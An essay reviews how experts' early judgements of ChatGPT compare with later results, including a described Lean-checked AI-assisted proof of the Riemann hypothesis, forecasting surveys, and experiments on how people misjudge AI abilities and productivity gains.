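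Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, was the most alarmed of the sceptics. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, Marcus (2022) argued that the systems were dangerous because they were unreliable, could produce misinformation automatically, and cost almost nothing to run. One of his examples of unreliability was a chatbot's explanation of why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. He argued that such errors would not bother propagandists who wanted to spread confusion. He also pointed out that Russian "troll farms" had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, whereas a custom language model now cost less than $500,000 to own. Marcus thought society was "almost certain" to face a tidal wave of misinformation, and called for bans on misleading automated posts, stricter checks on user accounts, new laws, and a new kind of AI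 that joined language models to databases and formal reasoning. *Communications of the ACM* reprinted the essay as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors went furthest in their criticism. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, argued that such programs had "ineradicable defects" because they worked differently from a mind. It said that a child learns a grammar from very little data, guided by an inborn sense of which languages are possible, while a program finds patterns in enormous amounts of data and predicts what is likely. The article used a falling apple to show what prediction leaves out. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction, but an explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that it would not have fallen without gravity. The article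 concluded that a mind that can explain also knows what could not happen, whereas language models cannot tell the possible from the impossible and would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as they learn English.

Other researchers worried that progress was too fast. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, told CBS News in March 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, whose early work LeCun had cited as evidence that ChatGPT was nothing new, signed it, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Eliezer Yudkowsky,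 who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, argued in TIME a week later that six months was far too little. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so all of them were reacting to more than ChatGPT.

### Novelty and everyday usefulness

LeCun was right about the techniques. OpenAI's staff gave much the same account, and other laboratories soon built comparable chatbots, as one would expect if there was "no secret behind it". His history gave DeepMind too much credit on one point, because researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike, who later worked on ChatGPT, together wrote the best-known early paper on training from human preferences in 2017.

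The claims about usefulness have held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. OpenAI's weekly user counts and Pew's surveys show that people did. LeCun thought language models were unfit to replace Google's search engine, but in May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above its ordinary results for US users.

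The two Princeton researchers were doubtful because GPT-3 had been out for two and a half years without producing the explosion of applications people had predicted. Only GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, had come close to the mainstream. The same slow start had led OpenAI's staff to bet on a small audience. Both groups took weak demand for GPT-3, an awkward developer tool, as a sign of weak demand for the technology.

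They also wrote that for many applications "even a 10% failure rate is too high". This is true of medical doses, but much everyday use is more forgiving, because a bad email draft wastes only a few seconds. Their three-part list has held up much better than their forecast. In the list, they predicted that language models would do best where someone can easily check the result, and models have since advanced furthest in programming and mathematics.

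### Errors and misinformation

Altman's warning about facts still applied to later models. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants, including ChatGPT, for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. About 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, most often with sources, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. News is a hard test because it changes daily, and laboratories have since released several generations of models. Still, hundreds of millions of people were using these products nearly three years after Altman's warning. In June 2025, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that people trusted ChatGPT a great deal even though it made things up.

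In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, LeCun explained why these failures persist. Experts correct a model's answers to common questions, he said, but people can ask endless questions, and covering more of them becomes "ridiculously expensive". On an unusual question, the system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". His explanation also fits the pattern of progress, since companies have improved the answers they can check or afford to correct more than the rest.

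Marcus's forecast about misinformation was right about supply. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 largely AI-written ones, many of them funded by advertising, as he had predicted. The effect on what people believe is harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had disagreed in 2022 that the web would "drown in an ocean of misinformation", examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). About half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the others could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were judging their own forecast, and their sample leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Their findings are evidence against the idea that AI misinformation had overwhelmed voters by 2024, but much weaker evidence about the effects of the better tools that came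 later.

### What the method could do

The hardest claims to judge were about what language models could ever do. In November 2022 ChatGPT could not multiply algebraic expressions. The most famous test of those claims came four years later, with the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out and had remained unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, and of a broader version of it, that he had worked out with Anthropic's language model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how, on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had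 released in September.

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so readers need to trust only the kernel and the wording of the theorem, not whoever or whatever wrote the steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers tested both within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

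This is an extreme case of Narayanan and Kapoor's first category. Claude can write a false step as fluently as a true one, but Lean rejects the false one. Generating text without regard for truth spoils an essay but does little damage when a machine can check every line.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against reading too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The result also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that many people had built over years and has no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and didn't generalize to much else.

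His point about guidance is sound for this proof but weaker for AI mathematics as a whole. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert work with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The point about checking is stronger, and Marcus deserves some credit for it. In 2022 he asked for language models joined to formal reasoning tools, and Claude with Lean is roughly such a system.

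Yudkowsky agrees with Marcus about the mechanism but draws the opposite conclusion. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He fears that this includes making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might soon produce one. So they disagree mainly about how much important work can be tested as cleanly as a proof. AI research is harder to test than mathematics but easier than business, because a researcher can measure whether a new training method raises a score but cannot so easily measure whether the resulting system is safe.

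Chomsky and his colleagues made claims specific enough to check, and several have failed. They suggested that a program "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to anyone. They did not report trying it, and current models read the sentence correctly. They also claimed that such programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages with "equal facility." Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained models on versions of English with reversed or shuffled words, or with grammar that depended on counting words, and the models learned these less well than ordinary English. The models were small and the languages artificial, but the claim was wrong in this case.

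Chomsky and colleagues based their moral criticism on a conversation about whether it would be right to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT declined to take a position and repeatedly described itself as an AI without personal views. They called this "moral indifference born of unintelligence", although they also noted that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted it. The restriction is the better explanation, because by Leike's account OpenAI's human raters had rewarded such disclaimers. The conversation therefore reveals little about the limits of the method.

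The argument about explanation is harder to dismiss. A proof establishes what must be true and rules out every alternative, which Chomsky and his co-authors said such programs could not do. But nobody can yet read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people have certainty about the result without the understanding that usually comes with it. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the mathematician Terence Tao places the result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

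LeCun's claim about text remains open, partly because the systems have changed. He told Manyika that a "pure" language model does not search through possible answers, and that a system which generates many candidates and picks the best is no longer pure. He also said that programs and mathematical proofs are easier to train on because a computer can run and check them. The leading systems now choose among candidates and train on output that a computer can check. What companies have built on top of plain text prediction can therefore be impressive even if everything LeCun said about plain text prediction is right.

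### How institutions acted on first impressions

In early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. Members earn points for answers, and ChatGPT let them produce answers in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the site received thousands of wrong answers, which were so convincing that experts had to vet them before removal. Marcus quoted the site's explanation that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low".

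Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers was a sensible response to a flood of answers that were quick to write and slow to check. Marcus feared that worthless code would drive programmers away and kill the site. Programmers did leave, but because they had begun to take their questions to the chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to those sites within six months of the launch.

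New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in early January 2023, citing harm to learning and doubts about safety and accuracy, though individual schools could still request access. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy in an article for the education news site Chalkbeat, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could offer. The chatbot's accuracy had not greatly improved in those four months, but Banks had come to accept that pupils would encounter the technology anyway, and the block could not cover their phones and home computers.

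Google treated ChatGPT as a commercial threat. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to AI products. In the ZDNet report, LeCun explained Google's earlier caution by saying that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". Within seven weeks of the Times report, Google announced a chatbot, Bard, whose first advertisement contained a factual error. Google's revenue from search and related services grew from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $198 billion in 2024. This growth does not show that the alarm was unwarranted, because Google spent those two years responding to the threat.

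### Who changed their mind

The sceptics have mostly accepted the results but kept their conclusions. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that people in the field, "including me", had been surprised by how well language models worked. He repeated in the interview with Manyika that he had not expected simple prediction to work so well for text, having spent a decade trying to do the same with video. But his forecast has become firmer, and at an event covered by Brown University (2026) in April, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from images, sound and other data, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the claim.

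The Riemann proof didn't change LeCun's mind. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported LeCun's reply that an AI which still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis do carry paying passengers, but they use systems built for driving, and LeCun was mocking the idea of one system that can do everything. Ten days after the proof, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported him arguing again that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

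Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of how useful AI will be more than their view of how quickly it will spread. They headed their 2022 conclusion "too early to tell if it will be transformative". Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. They still expect the transformation to take decades, because organizations adopt unreliable tools slowly.

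Mathematicians have changed their minds abruptly. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes colleagues in mathematics and theoretical computer science reacting to the recent proofs with "a mix of fascination and unease", whereas earlier advances of that size brought plain excitement. Organizers of one of the main theoretical computer science conferences are surveying researchers about how the conference should change. Because these researchers can judge the work for themselves, their reaction is better evidence than the argument on social media.

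### What surveys and forecasters expected

Individual experts choose when to speak, so surveys give a fairer picture of a whole field. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers when machines working unaided would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In summer 2022, the combined forecast of 738 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that when the group asked again in October 2023, the forecast from 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. The date had moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

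ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but so did GPT-4 and several rival chatbots, and AI Impacts did not follow individuals to ask what had changed their minds. The group also drew its 2022 sample from authors at two conferences and its 2023 sample from six publication venues, so part of the shift may come from the change in who was surveyed. Researchers already had access to closely related models in the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT mainly showed them how astonished everyone else was, whereas GPT-4 was a real advance.

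The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When the group asked the 2023 respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In 2022 it had been 2164. Answers to both questions moved earlier between the two surveys, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date.

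A tournament that began before the launch offers a cleaner test, since no participant could have had hindsight. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict, among other things, how well AI would score on several tests. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored the early questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI had achieved by mid-2025.

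| Test | Superforecasters (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists were no more accurate than the superforecasters on questions outside AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Four related tests are a small sample, and scoring well on an exam is a narrower achievement than being useful. But the errors were all underestimates, made by careful people with an incentive to be right.

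Some forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

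Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. This is better evidence than a striking demonstration, but it is still a single case. Ten days later Alpöge released his proof. According to Yudkowsky's post in Mowshowitz, only a week before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035.

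## How people judge general ability from a few answers

When Alexandr Wang and Yann LeCun disagreed about whether the Riemann proof was a sign of coming superintelligence, both judged AI's general ability from one thing it can or cannot do. The people who shared ChatGPT screenshots in December 2022 did the same with weaker evidence. Inferring one ability from another usually works when judging a person, but researchers have shown in several experiments that it misleads people about AI.

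### Why the step works for people

A stranger who explains a tax rule clearly can probably also read a contract and work out a percentage. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have seen the same pattern in mental tests ever since. People also learn skills in a rough order, so almost everyone who can solve an equation can add. A teacher can therefore learn a lot about a pupil from a few well-chosen questions.

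How well a language model does a task depends on how much similar text it trained on and whether its makers could check its answers to that kind of question. Neither has much to do with the order in which people learn things, which helps explain why the early ChatGPT could write a program but gave up on a puzzle about family relationships.

In a 2017 essay on AI predictions, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the resulting mistake as confusing performance with competence. Performance is what a system did on one occasion, and competence is the wider ability we would credit to a person who did the same thing. One of his examples was software that labels a photograph as showing people playing frisbee. A person who wrote that label would also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody eats one, but the labelling software of the time could not answer such questions. Today's chatbots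 answer them easily but have gaps on other tasks, so people can still make the same mistake.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, attacked a similar inference about the future. He called it the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that, after an early success, more of the same work will get researchers to their goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

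Simply extrapolating from ChatGPT in 2022 was a weak argument for rapid progress, but it would have produced better forecasts than most of the sceptics made. In four years, language models went from failing at school algebra to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. Dreyfus's warning is still a sound reason to be less confident, because an early success is little evidence about later obstacles.

### What people infer from one answer

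In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) directly measured how people generalize from answers they have seen to answers they have not. They call the rule people follow the "human generalization function".

The researchers recruited people on the survey site Prolific and asked each for 15 judgements. For each judgement, participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in the estimate showed how much seeing one answer had affected their expectations about the other question.

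The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains problems designed to be difficult for language models. The team collected 18,972 judgements.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not revise their estimates. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom would not change what people expected of its arithmetic. To find pairs that would change people's estimates, the team ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do this, and then used more such pairs in the next stage.

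People's inferences were fairly predictable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether someone would revise an estimate. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, and 32 per cent after a right one.

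In one example, people hardly change their expectations about a complex chemistry question when a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to change them when it gets the colour question wrong. This reasoning makes sense for a pupil, since one who fails an easy question is unlikely to manage a hard one.

Judging general ability from a few answers works badly for a language model. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, and people who saw this became more confident that it could solve a plain arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position in one puzzle, but failed another with almost identical wording.

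### How a better model can serve people worse

An ordinary test of a model uses a fixed set of questions. Vafa and his co-authors write the score as a sum over all the questions:

Test score = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer to it. The term t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the test that the question makes up. In everyday use, however, people choose the questions, and they choose the ones they think the model can answer. The score then becomes:

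Score in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The only change is that h(x | f), the share of people's actual use that goes to question x, depends on the model. As a result, a model that can answer everything a rival can, and more, can score lower than the rival in use, although it cannot on a fixed test.

The researchers illustrate this with two models. Both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users quickly see that Model A is good only for arithmetic. When they see Model B solve multivariable calculus, they conclude that it can do all of mathematics. The table shows this example with 100 questions of each kind.

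| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 100 wrong | 100 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | 100 wrong | 100 right |
| Score on a fixed test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What users trust it with | Arithmetic | All three |
| Score in use | 100% (100 of 100) | 67% (200 of 300) |

Model B's users get 200 right answers, compared with 100 for Model A's users, but Model B's users also get 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, people are better off with the weaker model. So misplaced trust may hardly matter when people use a model to draft emails, but it could be very serious when they ask about medical doses.

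To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. They scored how well these expectations matched the models' answers, giving misplaced confidence more weight as the stakes rose. For a user willing to rely on a model that seems more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who insists on 99 per cent confidence, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

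The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, and that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The first claim has some support, but the scores support the second only weakly. At the 99 per cent setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have trusted a model on the questions it got wrong. Judging from the figures, that trust averaged a little over 60 per cent for both models and was only a point or two higher for GPT-4. The score's adjustment also cancels out how often a model errs, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. People were about equally bad at anticipating the errors of weak and strong models, but someone who relied on GPT-4 would probably still have received fewer wrong answers.

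### Hard tasks done and easy tasks failed

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these inferences because they project human difficulty onto AI, assuming that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI.

The theory starts from how people judge one another. Suppose half the pupils in a school are strong at mathematics and half are weak, and a teacher sees a pupil attempt one problem. The middle columns of the table below show made-up success and failure rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

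| What the teacher sees | How often a strong pupil does this (%) | How often a weak pupil does this (%) | Chance that this pupil is strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60 | 10 | 86 |
| Solves an easy problem | 99 | 80 | 55 |
| Fails a hard problem | 40 | 90 | 31 |
| Fails an easy problem | 1 | 20 | 5 |

Solving an easy problem tells the teacher very little, because most pupils can do it. Solving a hard one or failing an easy one tells the teacher a great deal. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people apply the same logic to AI, but with a mistaken idea of which problems are hard for it. In their model, the difficulty people perceive is a weighted average:

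Perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, people judge the AI correctly. If λ is 1, they treat it exactly as they would a person.

To test this, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They gave the questions to adults online to measure how hard each one was for people, and then to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong, whether people found them easy or hard.

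The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on these questions, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get around 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and 65 per cent of the hardest. Each extra percentage point of human difficulty lowered their predictions by about a third of a point, half as much as it lowered predictions about people. Participants therefore projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but only partly. Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80 per cent, almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which questions it would fail.

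In the next stage, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one question and could revise their prediction for another. By the paper's estimates, a success on the hardest question raised predictions about 13 percentage points more than a success on the easiest, and a failure on the easiest lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on the hardest. These differences were errors, since ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the questions were for people.

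This helps explain why expectations of the same system can be too high and too low at once. Someone who sees a chatbot write a sonnet or pass a professional exam may assume it can do everything that a person with that ability can do. Someone who sees it miscount the letters in "strawberry", an example that Dreyfuss and Raux mention, may decide it is useless for anything harder. People mostly share screenshots of surprising successes and silly failures, so each side of an online argument has plenty of evidence that seems decisive.

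In principle, people could learn where an AI is strong by using it. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested this in January 2023 for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), asking 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the two kinds of partner to be about equally accurate on each topic.

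Participants who never saw the real scores rated the AI 3 points above themselves on average, but rated another person only 0.8 points above. Those who saw their partner's real score after every set adjusted their ratings quickly during the first four to six sets, then more slowly. After all 16 sets, those with the more accurate partners still rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

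Participants also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, and expected this much more strongly of the AI than of a person. They noticed some of its strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average. The experiment may exaggerate this mistake. To match the AI to human scores, the team chose different models for different topics, which gave the combined "AI system" human-like strengths and weaknesses. If a single model's abilities are more closely linked, the participants' assumption would have been less wrong about a real chatbot.

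When participants thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimates for a human partner but hardly at all for an AI partner. Dreyfuss and Raux found that how hard a question was for humans affected predictions about ChatGPT only half as much as predictions about people. These results suggest that people start with a higher opinion of AI than of other people, and adjust it partly by human standards.

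### What useless answers did to trust

Mathematics questions on a survey site are far from ordinary use, so Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, the parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to the closest one in a collection of questions with answers that staff have checked. The answers are therefore good, but Dewey sometimes answers the wrong question.

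Some wrong answers look more understandable than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, which is useless but on the subject. Another might get advice on baby food. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked the same question and received equally useless answers, but parents rated one answer as a far more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

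They then showed 905 current or expectant parents five conversations each. The first three were the same for everyone and contained good answers. The last two contained useless answers, and half of the parents saw the more reasonable kind while the other half saw the less reasonable kind. Both halves trusted Dewey less after the useless answers, but trust fell 75 per cent more among parents who saw the less reasonable ones. Their estimate of how often Dewey would answer a random question correctly also fell 80 per cent more.

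At the end, the parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes, 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) used it, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

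The researchers treat the larger loss of trust as a mistake, because Dewey is usually accurate despite its strange errors. Their criticism of the conclusion is fair, but it is harsh on the parents, who had seen only five answers and knew nothing about how Dewey matched questions. A person who confused car seats with baby food would be a poor adviser.

### What happened when developers timed themselves

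In these experiments, people judged AI systems that they had barely used for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with experienced programmers, run by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. The 16 programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

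Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers worked on 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

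The researchers also gave specialists in economics and machine learning detailed information about the trial and asked them to predict the result. The table shows what each group expected or believed, and what that would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
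| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The sample was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere between 2 and 39 per cent. But even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from a 20 per cent time saving. The developers had done the work themselves, yet they still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

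The specialists' forecasts fit the theory of projection quite well. They had to rely on what they already knew about AI, such as its impressive scores on coding tests and earlier experiments in which it had sped people up. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI finished 56 per cent faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which language models had probably seen many times in training. Becker and colleagues studied projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. A person who could write a web server quickly would probably also be of some use on a larger project, but that inference was much less safe for AI in early 2025.

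The developers' mistake is harder to explain in this way, because they were judging time they had already spent, not tasks they had yet to see. Perhaps working with AI takes less effort, and people mistake that for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 short tasks of four types, each at two levels of difficulty. Participants expected AI to save them about 68 seconds and misjudged how much time it actually saved. This happened with every type of task, and difficulty made no significant difference. If projection were the main cause, difficulty should have mattered. So the developers' error probably reflects a second weakness in how people judge AI, which would remain even if they knew exactly which tasks it was good at.

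Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. They warned that many of these were particular to experienced developers working on projects they knew well, and that later models might produce a speedup even in that setting.

Later models probably did. METR began a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them harder to recruit.

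METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. But they probably understate the saving, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

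The developers' original forecast of a 24 per cent time saving may have been wrong when they made it but about right a year later, since it lies within the range METR estimated for the returning developers. People's beliefs about a fast-improving technology can become accurate without their learning anything new.

Self-reports remain hard to interpret. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR asked. One reason for the gap is that people use AI to speed through jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The survey drew heavily on volunteers and METR's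 contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

METR examined seven people who had said, in answer to at least two questions, that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the change.

A more recent pilot avoids both the refusals and the self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants eight hours of work to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants had less reason to drop out because nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot only compares the two models, so it doesn't measure how long the task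 would take without AI.

### Does human-like language make the problem worse?

Critics of AI coverage often blame words such as "thinks" and "understands" for misleading the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 815 people in the United States (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests what to watch or buy) and made two versions of each. For example, one version said that nobody fully understood how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them.

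Most participants (718) answered questions before and after reading one of these versions. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared how well the answers fitted two possibilities, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. No effect was the better fit for 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was unclear.

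The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI instead, and they became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. This makes the first result more convincing, because it shows that a single reading session could change people's views and that the questions could detect the change. It also suggests that the rise in news about AI's dangers after ChatGPT's launch is more likely to have affected public opinion than journalists' habit of writing about chatbots as if they were people. However, Hou and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and years of describing chatbots this way could still gradually influence opinion.

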